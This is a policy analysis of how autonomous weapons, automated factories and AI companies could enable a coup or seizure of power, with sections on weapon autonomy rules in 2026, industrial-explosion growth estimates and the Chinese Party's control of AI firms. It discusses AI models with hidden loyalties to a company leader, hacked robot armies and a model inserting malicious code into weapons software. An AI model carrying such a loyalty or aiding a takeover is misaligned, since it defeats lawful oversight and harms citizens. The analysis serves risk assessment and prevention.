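Soldiers may refuse to attack a crowd because they fear what their colleagues will think or because they have relatives in it. Neither reason applies to autonomous weapons, so someone who controls enough of them doesn't have to persuade anyone to join him, although he still has to worry about everyone else who is armed.

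### Four ways to control an automated force

A bad command structure is the simplest of the four military paths to seizing power that Forethought describes, because it requires no secrecy. Under pressure from a head of state, engineers might train an army's robots to obey both the law and the commander-in-chief, without specifying which takes priority when they conflict. In some situations, the robots would then carry out an illegal order.

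Singular loyalty could arise this way without anyone planning a coup. It is also unclear whether American law would prevent it. Davidson thinks the spirit of the constitution plainly rules out a robot army that does whatever the president says. He is less confident about the text, because it contains no provisions for robots.

He doesn't expect a president with such an army to shoot many people, because looking legitimate helps a ruler. The president would ignore one check on his power after another, and could order drones to make protesters go home. Training the robots to check the law would help, but Forethought warns that military leaders could use AI to write justifications that lead the robots to support a coup anyway.

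Automating the armed forces favours the head of state and could leave senior officers weaker than they are now. A president who wants soldiers to do something illegal has to go through officers who can refuse. If automated forces take orders directly from him, he can bypass those officers. A general could use the forces to seize power only if they obeyed his orders over the president's.

A company leader would probably need a secret loyalty instead, but not every machine would have to have it. Davidson told the AXRP podcast that 10% of the machines would be enough if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

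Hacking favours whoever has AI that is much better than anyone else's at breaking into computers. Forethought argues that such a hacker might be able to capture enough machines at once, because a single project's AI might design most of an army's weapons in a hurry and reuse the same software, so a few flaws would expose most of the force. In its hypothetical scenario, the hacker is a president who uses the captured machines to impose martial law after the legislature opposes him. But defenders with equally good AI could find the flaws first, and a hacker might lose control of the machines once their owners noticed.

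Only the fourth path, a rapid and secret build-up, works even if the state hasn't already deployed autonomous weapons. A company leader would need automated factories for it, but a head of state or senior officer might need only a personal guard bought through army procurement.

### Would a few battalions of machines be enough?

A few battalions of soldiers have been enough to stage a coup. Whether a few battalions of machines could do the same depends on why the other forces stay out of it.

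Suppose ten equally strong battalions can reach the capital within a day, and plotters control three of them. The plotters outnumber their opponents as long as no more than two of the other seven resist. More generally, if plotters control a share *s* of the forces within reach, and a share *r* of the rest resists, the plotters are stronger when *r* < *s*/(1 − *s*). Plotters with 30% of the forces are therefore stronger if less than about 43% of the rest resists, but with 10% of the forces, they are stronger only if less than about 11% does.

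In a human army, *r* depends on what soldiers believe about one another, so a convincing broadcast can bring it close to zero within hours. In an automated army, *r* depends on what the machines do when it is unclear who is in charge. If they do nothing, *r* is zero and a tenth of the force is more than enough. If they defend the lawful government, *r* could be close to one, and the plotters would need about half the force. If they obey whoever sends orders through the usual channel, a plotter who controls the channel needs no force of his own. The few-battalions point could therefore understate or overstate the danger from machines, depending on which response is built into them, a choice most armies have had no reason to make yet.

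For some time, most of the bystanders would still be human, and machines might be worse than soldiers at convincing them. When a regiment surrounds the parliament, everyone can see that several hundred people have agreed to take part, whereas robots would show only that someone controls them. Soldiers elsewhere might suspect a hack and resist, especially if their officers had warned them of one. But the plotters would have fewer accomplices who could reveal the plot, and their robots wouldn't back down in front of a crowd.

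A force also has to hold what it takes. Infantry can guard a ministry, search it and detain the people inside. A small flying drone can kill a minister but can do little of this other work, and any machine needs power, spare parts and technicians, who might refuse to help. The number of machines needed is therefore very uncertain. A few hundred exploding drones may be more destructive than a battalion in a war, but they are not equivalent to one for holding a captured building.

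### How autonomous are weapons in 2026?

The US Defense Department distinguishes three levels of weapon autonomy, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* explains them with examples from recent wars. The table adds weapons that a person steers nearly all the way to the target. Its last column is an inference about coups.

| Kind of weapon | Who chooses the target | Example | Whose refusal could still stop it |
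|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely operated | A pilot | Earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600, which people largely piloted until the final dive | The pilot of each weapon |
| Semi-autonomous | An operator, who picks a target or a specific group of targets | The Ukrainian drones that struck airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025 | Operators, who may each handle several weapons |
| Operator-supervised | The weapon, while a person watches and can intervene | The Altius drone, as its American maker Anduril has marketed it | Supervisors, if they act in time |
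| Fully autonomous | The weapon, once someone has activated it | Russia's V2U, according to Ukrainian intelligence | Whoever launches it |

The boundary between human-operated and autonomous weapons is blurry. In the Ukrainian raid, operators chose the final target groups on their screens, but the drones could correct their course after losing the radio signal and pick out targets using onboard cameras. A Turkish Kargu-2 drone may have attacked retreating fighters in Libya without a data link to its operator. Some analysts called it fully autonomous, but its manufacturer disputes this.

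Just Security notes that armies field some weapons as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must approve each attack by an Altius drone, although the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself. If only a rule keeps a human operator involved, a commander could remove the operator in a coup by changing the rule.

A coup might not need full autonomy. Anduril describes teams of its drones working "under the command of a single human operator". If one operator could direct 20 armed machines (an invented ratio), 2,000 machines would need 100 operators. A plotter might find 100 people he trusts much more easily than 2,000, but they could still leak the plan or refuse to act. Troops loyal to the government could also jam the remote-control signal, though Russia's V2U drone reportedly selects and attacks targets even when jamming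 cuts off radio control.

No report suggests that the United States has deployed fully autonomous offensive weapons. Just Security says a natural reading of Pentagon policy is that it doesn't currently authorise them, but the department hasn't said so directly. When the department revised the policy, Directive 3000.09, in 2023, an official told Breaking Defense that it doesn't ban any particular weapon. It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because no single level of judgement suits every case.

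In mid-2026 the White House told the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. Congress may also write part of it into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would keep the same wording and require systems to let people exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over force.

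These rules give little protection against coups. They exist to prevent machines from killing people whom no human meant to attack, but a general who orders drones to surround the legislature is exercising human judgement. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires those who use the weapons to follow the law of war and the rules of engagement, but it relies on commanders to do so. It also excludes unarmed machines and cyber capabilities. A plotter could arm a general-purpose robot later, and the hacking path starts with a cyber capability.

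American forces are spending heavily to catch up. At a March hearing, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) heard that drones weighing less than 20 pounds are now central to reconnaissance, targeting and strikes. The budget request for autonomous warfare is larger than the $52.8 billion requested for the whole Marine Corps, according to The Cipher Brief's *Pentagon's Bet on Autonomous Warfare*. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, says on its *Autonomous Warfare* page that the aim is to replace "our troops in harm's way" with machines. If that succeeds, it will save soldiers' lives, but it will also leave fewer people who could refuse an order.

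There is less evidence about China. In the Department of War's June memo *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that America's adversaries together produce millions of unmanned systems a year. He didn't give a separate figure for China or say how many of the systems are armed or autonomous. China's army already answers to the Communist Party, so a Chinese leader would face less dispute over whom its machines should obey.

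The wars of 2025 and 2026 mostly demonstrate the ability to find and destroy things. The weapons in the table blow themselves up or attack from the air. None could occupy a building, so by the definition used here, the stage of automated forces hasn't begun.

### Would armies be too slow and too careful?

Many people expect armies to automate slowly and to guard their command structures closely. The American record supports the first expectation. Hegseth conceded in a June memo that the United States "has been slow to field these capabilities at scale", three years into a worldwide surge in production. Officers also have good professional reasons to distrust a machine that might disobey them or obey an enemy.

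Forethought expects competition to overcome this caution, because an army that waited would fear defeat and officials could dismiss the risk of a coup as speculative. No army has yet faced that much pressure, but one American decision shows how officials respond to milder pressure. On 28 September 2026, Hegseth signed a memo to field counter-drone weapons faster. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that legal reviews should take no more than 10 days once reviewers have the information they need. The services may not repeat a safety review unless something important has changed. Officials can give interim approval when tests suggest the risk is manageable, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation.

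This is decent evidence that war abroad can shorten testing at home. It is weaker evidence about autonomous armies, because counter-drone weapons are mainly defensive and the memo leaves the rules for using them unchanged. They would also help a garrison loyal to the government defend itself if someone sent drones against it. The Pentagon was still working out the details in November, when Hegseth issued a corrected version of the memo (Vincent 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

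Longer testing wouldn't necessarily solve the problem either. Reviewers who check whether a weapon is safe and lawful don't have to consider whom it would obey if the president and the courts disagreed, so someone would have to add that test.

Armies probably guard their command structures well against foreign spies, hackers and mutinous junior officers, which makes secret loyalties and hacking harder. But these protections don't stop a head of state who is at the top of the command structure, and a more reliable chain of command would make his orders more certain to be carried out. So the objection is much stronger against a takeover by a company leader than against one by a president.

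### The commander, the general and the supplier

Armies have long depended on companies for weapons, but Davidson told AXRP that he knows of no arms manufacturer that has used its products to stage a coup. He gives two reasons. The weapons needed soldiers to operate them, and the state had trained those soldiers. The weapons also came from several companies, which would have had to conspire. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and a single dominant AI developer could remove the need for a conspiracy between companies. The closest recent case may be Yevgeny Prigozhin, who supplied the Russian state with mercenaries. He marched them towards Moscow in 2023 before giving up, but unlike an AI company, he had his own soldiers.

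Suppose a president orders an automated brigade to close the legislature. If the machines refuse because of how the company trained them, control of the model matters more, because the president needs the company, or someone else with the skill and access, to retrain them. If the machines obey, command matters more. The company's leader may learn about the order from the news, and an army that runs its own copies on its own network can decline a software update meant to disable them. The exception is when the machines have a hidden loyalty to the company's leader, because then the president was never really in command.

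The supplier's influence depends on how much the army still needs it after delivery. If the software runs on the company's computers, or stops working well without frequent updates, the company can cut off access or stop the updates. Hegseth's June memo may weaken this dependence. It created a single manager for most of the department's unmanned systems, who sets common technical standards. These make it easier to replace one company's software with another's, although they could also reduce the number of systems a hacker needs to break into.

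Since 8 September, Pentagon rules have also required a person to review and approve any change that AI makes to software functions critical to safety or security, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Teams must record which models they used, and the department can audit the AI services. These rules should make it harder for a disloyal model to insert malicious code into weapons software. They help less if the weapon runs on a model with a hidden loyalty, because reviewers can't find that loyalty by reading ordinary code.

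Senior officers could gain a great deal from the way the United States is now organising its autonomous forces. The manager whose post was created in June can direct budgets, decide when a system is ready for mass production and halt its fielding. The manager also decides what information to classify and leads the department's dealings with Congress on these programmes. But the manager can't order these forces into action, because under the memo the manager's authority "does not extend to the operational employment of military forces".

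A planned Autonomous Warfare Command could combine two jobs that the American military normally separates. Combatant commands normally direct operations, while the services recruit people and buy equipment. The new command would also have some control over people, money and purchasing, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress*. Hegseth announced it on 30 September and said that a four-star officer would lead it and that it would have "service-like authorities", according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). Congress still had to approve the command at the time, and the target date is 1 October 2027.

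There are ordinary reasons for this design, and nothing suggests that anyone wants it for a coup. Hegseth's stated reason is that the existing system for buying weapons can't keep pace with the battlefield. Much is also undecided. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will set up its own component of the command. This might keep control of the machines spread among several officers. But if one officer chose the machines, oversaw their testing and commanded them, fewer independent people could notice if the machines obeyed the wrong person.

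That officer would still be in a weaker position than the president, who could dismiss him. To resist dismissal, he would need the machines to keep obeying him afterwards, which would require help from whoever controls their command codes or software. A general and a supplier might be more dangerous together than either alone, since the general could explain the machines' presence in the capital and the supplier could make them ignore the president.

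The head of state is the most dangerous of the three if the machines openly obey the commander-in-chief and the army can run them without outside help. The supplier is more dangerous only if the army's tests have missed a hidden loyalty to it. The supplier's open influence is greatest before delivery, when it can still insist that the machines refuse illegal orders and the army has no other automated force to use instead. If there are several suppliers, though, the army could buy from one that doesn't insist on this.

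## How much depends on robots and automated factories?

It seems possible to seize a government and keep it before machines can do physical work, since rulers have often done so for decades with human workers and soldiers. Outproducing the rest of the world, or ruling without any need for workers, does seem to require machines that do physical work. Until then, even a ruler with an army of machines would need people to grow food, repair power lines and run the factories that replace lost machines.

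### Three phases of an industrial explosion

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar divide the automation of physical work into three phases in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. They expect this automation to start later and go more slowly than the rapid improvement of AI itself. A developer can run millions of copies of a new AI system at once, but would need years to build millions of robots.

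At first, people would still do the physical work and AI would direct them. Workers might carry phones with cameras and microphones so an AI system could watch and advise them in real time. Davidson and Hadshar estimate a gain of about 2 times from more productive workers, 3 times from better-run organisations and 2 times from office workers moving into manual jobs. That multiplies to 12, which they round to about 10.

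This gain would happen only once, and 10 is probably too high. Good firms tend to have good workers, so multiplying the first two factors may count some of the gain twice. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses lower figures in *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3*. In his data, an American plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more output from the same inputs than an average one, and he thinks AI could remove only about a third of the differences between plants.

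In the second phase, robots replace the workers, and robot factories build more robot factories. A network of factories could make all of its own parts and machines, so no single robot would need to copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways how long the number of robots would initially take to double. American manufacturing adds about $1 of value a year for every $2 of physical capital, which suggests a doubling time of two years, and they think AI management could shorten this to a year or less. The second method assumes that a humanoid robot costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year. It would pay for itself in five months, but building factories quickly is expensive, so they again arrive at about a year. The appendix ends with an estimate of "a few years", which better reflects the uncertainty. The most recent doubling of the number of robots in the world took six years.

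Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Going by other industries, the number of robots might double one to five times before the growth rate doubled. Suppose the growth rate doubles after every three doublings in the number of robots, and the first three take a year each. The next three would take six months each, and the following three would take three months each. After five and a quarter years, there would be 512 times as many robots.

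The third phase is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build almost any structure. Small things reproduce faster than large ones, and fruit fly populations can double in days, so Davidson and Hadshar think the number of machines could eventually double in days or weeks. Fruit flies are proof that something with a brain can reproduce that fast, but not that engineers could make such a thing build a modern economy. This phase matters least for a seizure of power, because someone with hundreds of times more industry than anyone else would hardly need nanotechnology to seize power.

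### Binder's calculation

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reaches a similar doubling time from much more detailed data. It assumes that AI can do the cognitive work humans do, and can therefore operate robots, but that there is no other new technology. Binder uses input-output tables, in which the American government records what each of 402 industries buys from every other. The most recent tables with this much detail cover 2017. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he was right to within a couple of percentage points.

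For each industry, Binder takes the materials it uses up, the buildings and equipment it needs, and how fast these wear out. He then replaces the workers with robots and computers. At $30 an hour, a robot that works around the clock does about $260,000 of work a year, so if it costs $30,000 it pays for itself in six weeks. Next, he assumes that nobody consumes anything and the economy reinvests all its output. Finally, he looks for the fastest rate at which all the industries can grow together, using a method from the mathematician John von Neumann. That means finding a growth rate *g* and a mix of outputs *x* for which

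*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gKx*

Here *Ax* is the goods that production uses up, *Dx* is the replacements for worn-out capital, and *Kx* is the stock of capital, which has to grow at rate *g*. The doubling time is ln 2/*g*, or about 0.69/*g*.

The technical version, *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1*, uses 398 sectors and adds complications one at a time. The figures below assume that factories run day and night, with pauses for maintenance.

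| What Binder has included so far | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| The cost of robots and computers | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| More expensive mining and energy | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| Consumption of nearly half the output | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

With construction delays included, output doubles in well under two years, as Binder claims, but only if people consume very little of it. If factories ran the same hours as they do now, the doubling times in the last two rows would be about 1.5 and 3 years.

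Binder also writes that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly, but his technical figures suggest that it would. At present operating hours, the increase lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1.

Growth could also be faster. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3* finds a doubling time of four to eight months if industries can switch to methods that suit cheap labour, such as those of a 1947 steel mill with many workers and little machinery. Binder calls that part "a grab bag of different effects", and its estimate deserves less weight than the one-year figure.

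The calculation is good evidence that shortages of machinery and materials wouldn't keep growth near today's rates if AI could do all the work. But someone who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, objected that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is. The objection seems fair, since Binder assumes the hardest step.

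### The slow start

Even if capable AI arrived tomorrow, the economy couldn't grow at these rates straight away, because too little of its output is machinery. Machinery is about 1% of American output today, but it would be about 17% in Binder's fastest-growing economy. Binder models the change from one to the other in *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2*. In his model, energy output, which he treats as the best single measure of the economy's size, takes roughly four to five years to double and a little over two more years to double again. The number of robots rises from almost none to tens of millions within the first few years.

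Workers might have more power during those years. Binder expects investors to outbid one another for machinery and construction workers, and thinks more people might work in factories during the boom. A strike by the people building the first automated factories could delay everything that follows.

The boom could happen without government money. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2* includes a simpler model in which investors put 13% of GDP each year into an automated sector that reinvests everything it makes, and total output doubles in about five years. If they invest only 0.1% of GDP each year, doubling takes about twelve years. In the United States, 0.1% of GDP is roughly $30 billion a year, which a large technology company could afford. But twelve years would give a worried government plenty of time to intervene.

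### What a head start is worth

The earlier formula for a lead in AI capability also applies to industry. If one of two equal countries starts growing *L* years before the other, it ends up with 2^(*L*/*d*) times as much output, where *d* is the doubling time in years.

| Head start | Output doubles every year | Every 2 years | Every 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
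| 2 years | 4 times | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 5 years | 32 times | 5.7 times | 2.4 times |

Binder says that a two-year head start means four times the production. That is correct once output doubles every year, but the right-hand column is closer during the slow start he describes. The leader would at first have only about 1.4 times the production, and might still be behind a rival that began with more factories, as China would.

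A country's willingness to go without consumer goods could matter as much as its head start. In Binder's example, two countries start out equal, but one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half. After two years, the first produces twice as much as the second. A government that can ignore its citizens' wishes may find it easier to reinvest more. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI and still win the race to industrial dominance.

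It is unclear how large a lead someone would need to dominate other countries. A state with nuclear weapons might deter a rival with four times its industry. Deterring a rival with 32 times its industry would probably be harder, because that rival could build far more missile defences and systems for finding submarines.

### Robots in late 2026

The robots of 2026 couldn't start an industrial explosion. The market analyst Wang (2026) reports in *Humanoid robot production surges* that manufacturers made more than 20,000 humanoid robots in 2025, about ten times as many as in 2024, but that customers put only around 10% of them to practical use. The research firm Omdia counted only about 13,000 shipments that year, as Ngo (2026) reports in *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals*. Makers shipped about 19,100 in the first half of 2026, and TechNode's *Chinese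 makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives a projection of 60,000 for the full year. Binder's model passes 20 million robots after about four years, more than 300 times the number projected to ship in 2026.

Humanoid robots are now limited more by what they can do on their own than by their price or speed. *Chinese robots have captivated the world* (2026) describes a livestreamer in Hangzhou who paid $30,000 for his first humanoid, the price Binder assumes. He rents his robots out for about $443 a day to draw crowds at exhibitions, and calls today's robots "basically oversized toys" because they can't operate on their own. Humanoids work at about 20% of human speed, according to TV Azteca's *Hacen Kung-fu pero fallan en las fábricas*. Even at that speed, a $30,000 robot that could do every task would pay for itself in about seven months.

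The main problem is that robots can do few tasks reliably. Xiaomi says its robot's success rate at supplying nuts on a car production line rose from 90.2% in March to 98% in July, against about 99% for people. According to Chip.pl's *Robot awansował z praktykanta. Tylko jeden punkt dzieli robota Xiaomi od człowieka* (2026), this still means almost eight failures in an eight-hour shift, compared with fewer than four for a person. The article adds that nobody outside the company knows how often someone had to step in. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) reports that robots are entering Chinese factories "one station and one repetitive task at a time".

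Tests by researchers give a wider range of results. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) tried several general-purpose robot control models on tasks that need common sense, and none succeeded more than 30% of the time on any task. They always failed when the object was inside a container. General AI models now seem to be better at controlling robots than models that specialise in it. In *On Agentic Manipulation Policies*, Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues (2026) let Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 control real robot arms at Apple on tasks such as nesting cups and sorting tools. It succeeded in 104 of 108 trials, while two specialist models succeeded in 49 and 30. But it was very slow. A successful trial took 280 seconds on average, and the arm spent about three quarters of that time waiting for the model to reason. The researchers say the approach is not yet practical.

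In simulated tasks with the same control software, success rose from 35% with the older Opus 4.5 to 83% with Opus 5.5. If this continues, robots could improve about as fast as general AI does, without huge robot training datasets. That would weaken the case for Wang's forecast that humanoids won't reach a commercial turning point until after 2032, because immature AI and scarce data are two of the bottlenecks he names. But he also names poor hardware endurance, which a better language model wouldn't fix, and running a steelworks is much harder than picking up cups in a laboratory.

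### What could hold back the factories

Some tasks may take a long time to automate. The economists Jones and Tonetti argue in a very preliminary paper that the tasks people still do will constrain output, even when machines do most of the others. Binder replies that if people had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to that one, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers.

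This reply works for tasks that most people could learn quickly, but it works badly if the last tasks need rare skills, such as adjusting the machines that make advanced chips. The few people with those skills could stop production by refusing to work, so even a ruler who no longer feared a general strike might have to treat them very well.

Chips may be a bottleneck even if machines can do all the work. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* thought that doubling the output of advanced chips every year might be the hardest part of an industrial explosion. Binder answered that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, so it could expand that industry early, but he conceded that he hadn't looked into it in detail. His model also leaves out foreign trade, and no real country makes everything that advanced chip production needs. Politics can cut a country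 off from the world's largest supplier, as when the Trump administration banned imports of new Chinese humanoids in July 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job* (2026). Until a ruler's factories could do without foreign parts, other governments would keep some leverage over that ruler.

Permits are a simpler obstacle. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. For his fastest estimates, Binder assumes that AI removes all regulatory delays, which is an assumption about how governments will act. He expects regulation to slow the boom without stopping it, because a state that refused robots would fall behind its neighbours economically. He is probably right that a permanent worldwide ban is unlikely. Local refusals could still matter to a company that wanted to build a private industrial base,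 because it would need somebody to grant it land and electricity, whereas a head of state can waive the permits.

Too little demand might also limit growth. Another commenter wondered who would buy all the cars if the economy doubled every month. One answer was that spending on an arms race has no limit. If so, the fastest growth may depend on military rivalry, and much of what the new factories made would be weapons.

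### Power without robots

In an executive coup, the president takes over a functioning state, so farmers and electricians mostly go on working as before. A ruler who keeps their cooperation can last a long time, as North Korea's ruling family has since 1948. AI could make such rule more secure by reading officials' messages and identifying those who might defect. This would require no robots or automated factories, because the phones and cameras it needs already exist.

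Cyber operations also work without robots, but they are better at disrupting systems than running them. Someone with a large lead in hacking could shut down a rival's power grid, steal its AI models or delay its automated factories. The victims would start to disconnect and rebuild their systems, so the attacker would need to take control fairly quickly, which usually requires people or machines on the ground.

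Persuasion can win an election or convince soldiers that a coup has already succeeded. But persuasion alone is a weak basis for lasting power, because people can change their minds. Power won this way would last longer if the winner used it to change the courts and the army before losing people's support.

Human workers could take their orders from AI, which is probably the least discussed possibility. Monitoring that helps workers do their jobs better also lets the employer see who is slow, reluctant or talking to a union. AI could divide a secret project among thousands of contractors so that hardly any of them understood what they were building. The Manhattan Project did something similar with human managers, and most of its workers didn't know they were helping to make a bomb. AI could make this kind of secret project much easier to organise, but the workers could still refuse or talk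 once they realised what the project was for.

A country that used AI to direct its workers might also outproduce others before it had many robots. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that this could raise output tenfold, but even a tripling would be a bigger advantage than a two-year head start in robots, if the number of robots doubled every two years. The advantage might not last, though, because AI direction is mostly software and could spread quickly.

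| Form of dominance | Does it need robots? |
|---|---|
| Seizing a national government | No. People can do the physical work, and some routes need no force |
| Keeping that government for decades | No, though the ruler still needs workers and soldiers to cooperate |
| Ruling without needing the population's work | Yes, for food, power, repairs and weapons |
| Outproducing the rest of the world | Yes, apart from a one-off gain from directing human workers |
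| Disabling other states with cyberattacks | No, but occupying them would take soldiers or machines |

### Who would own the factories?

Full automation would shift income from workers to whoever owns the machines. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews economic models and finds that automating all production would greatly raise growth and reduce labour's share of income. By default, the owners would be whoever paid for the factories, including manufacturers, robot makers and perhaps AI companies. Chinese state bodies spent more than $230 million on humanoid robots and related systems in the first half of 2026, so governments may own some of the factories from the start.

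An AI company might control factories it doesn't own if their machines depended on its models. The Apple experiments give some reason to doubt this, because two companies' models performed similarly. With the same control software, Google's Gemini 4 Argon succeeded 86% of the time on the simulated tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded 83% of the time. If a factory owner can replace one company's model with the other's, neither company has much control over the factory. The risk would be much greater if one company were far ahead, or if a company's models had a hidden loyalty.

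Governments have an advantage over private owners because factories can't move. An AI company's researchers can resign when the state takes over, but an automated steelworks can run without anyone's cooperation. The state can also tax it. Binder shares Hadshar's worry about governments that depend on revenue from AI, and warns that full automation "could make every state a petrostate". Shares held by millions of people would spread the income more widely, but the shareholders would rely on courts to protect them. If a head of state also commanded obedient automated forces, legal ownership might not matter much.

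## Does China pass through the same stages in the same order?

China appears to be in the first two stages at once. Private firms build and own its best AI models, as they do in the United States, but the Communist Party can already stop those firms from releasing a model, accepting a foreign buyer or sending engineers abroad. Chinese company leaders are therefore unlikely to get the period of loose supervision that could make American ones dangerous. The later stages might also come in a different order, because China is stronger in manufacturing than in advanced AI.

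A Chinese head of state would also have fewer formal checks to remove. Xi Jinping leads the Party, the state and the armed forces, and in 2018 the legislature abolished the limit on presidential terms. The remaining checks on him are mostly informal. Other senior figures could unite against him, and officials and soldiers could fail to carry out his orders. If AI concentrated power in China, it would mostly do so by removing these informal checks, which could happen without any visible seizure of power.

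### How the Party steers AI companies

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that the Chinese Communist Party has so many ways to influence private companies that it has little need to own them, an arrangement it calls "state steering". Many people in Washington assume that Beijing could nationalise its leading AI developers overnight, which the article calls partly true and mostly misleading.

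Some of this steering happens inside the company. The Party's constitution calls for a Party organisation in any firm with at least three Party members, and Chinese law requires companies to support that organisation's activities. In state-owned firms, the Party committee discusses major decisions before the board does. Its role in private firms is less clear. A committee can keep the Party informed about the firm, but there is no public evidence that one has decided which models a leading AI developer trains.

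The state can also buy a very small stake with special rights, often called a golden share. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and is now a major AI developer, and got one of the subsidiary's three board seats. The American government owns almost 10% of Intel but got no board seat with its stake.

Since August 2023, companies have had to register most public chatbots and pass a security assessment before launching them. These rules don't apply to models used only inside a company, so a Chinese chief executive could have exclusive access to a new model, just as an American one could. The assessments mostly concern what a chatbot tells its users, so they are a poor test for secret loyalties. But officials also investigate companies after launch. *Побоюються витоку технологій* (InternetUA, September 2026) relayed a report that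 the internet regulator was examining two leading developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, on suspicion of passing users' queries to Anthropic's Claude.

Chinese officials have quickly tightened their control over AI staff. In March 2025 Beijing reportedly only "advised" AI executives not to travel to the United States, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. By 2026 some founders, researchers and executives at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval for any trip abroad. The authorities decide whom to restrict based on their importance to the country, as well as their rank or employer (The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*).

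In September the restrictions reached some families. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need approval even for short trips. The restriction isn't a complete ban, and it is unclear how many families it affects. National rules in force since 15 September also let officials stop citizens from leaving if they have broken technology-export rules in a way that may endanger China's industrial or technological security.

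American companies have some defence against a state takeover because their researchers can leave. These restrictions weaken that defence in China. A Chinese researcher can still resign, but may not be able to take valuable knowledge to a foreign rival. A founder thinking of defying the Party also has to consider what would happen to their family.

The Chinese government can use its control over foreign investment against companies that have already left China. The AI company Manus started in China and moved to Singapore, and the American company Meta then bought it for $2 billion. Beijing demanded that Meta unwind the purchase, reportedly barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving China during its investigation, and moved to limit American investment in sensitive technology firms. On 1 July 2026 the government announced further rules on Chinese companies that expand abroad, according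 to TechNews' *中國加強監管海外投資，限制 AI 高科技人才外流* (2026).

State computing projects may eventually give officials the most control over training. The agency that supervises China's largest state-owned firms is pushing them to invest more in computing power. The current five-year plan also covers government purchases of computing services, computing power leasing, model evaluation, and a national system to monitor and allocate computing capacity. A developer that depended on this capacity might need official support for every large training run. Companies with their own big data centres, such as Alibaba, would depend on it much less.

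China also has a policy of joining civilian and military research, called military-civil fusion, but it may have affected AI developers less than its name suggests. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese AI labs have been deeply involved in the country's military industry, whereas American intelligence agencies and the Pentagon use models from American labs, and Anthropic has placed engineers inside the NSA. But a lack of public evidence means less in China, where journalists and courts can reveal much less about military contracts and no company could fight the defence ministry in open court as Anthropic fought the Pentagon.

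The claim that China has no company-led stage is roughly half true. Chinese officials have more control over companies' releases, staff and ownership than American officials do, and they had much of it before the current models existed. But as far as outsiders can tell, Chinese companies still decide what to train, as American companies do.

### What the Party needs from the companies

The Party can force companies to cooperate, but it can't make them build better models than American companies. China's leading labs need excellent engineers, contact with researchers elsewhere, paying customers and room to experiment. The Cairo Review warns that a nationalised lab could lose its best people, slow down and fall behind, even with privileged access to state computers. Chinese policymakers seem to recognise this. Their policy documents emphasise better pay, easier movement between companies and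 research institutes, and support for private firms. A 2025 law also reaffirmed the place of private business in the economy.

The Party can stop a billionaire's plans within days, but it cannot order private investors to be confident afterwards. In 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators. They soon halted the share sale of his payments company, Ant Group, and he largely disappeared from public life. In February 2025 Xi invited him to a televised meeting with other entrepreneurs, including DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and encouraged them to keep investing.

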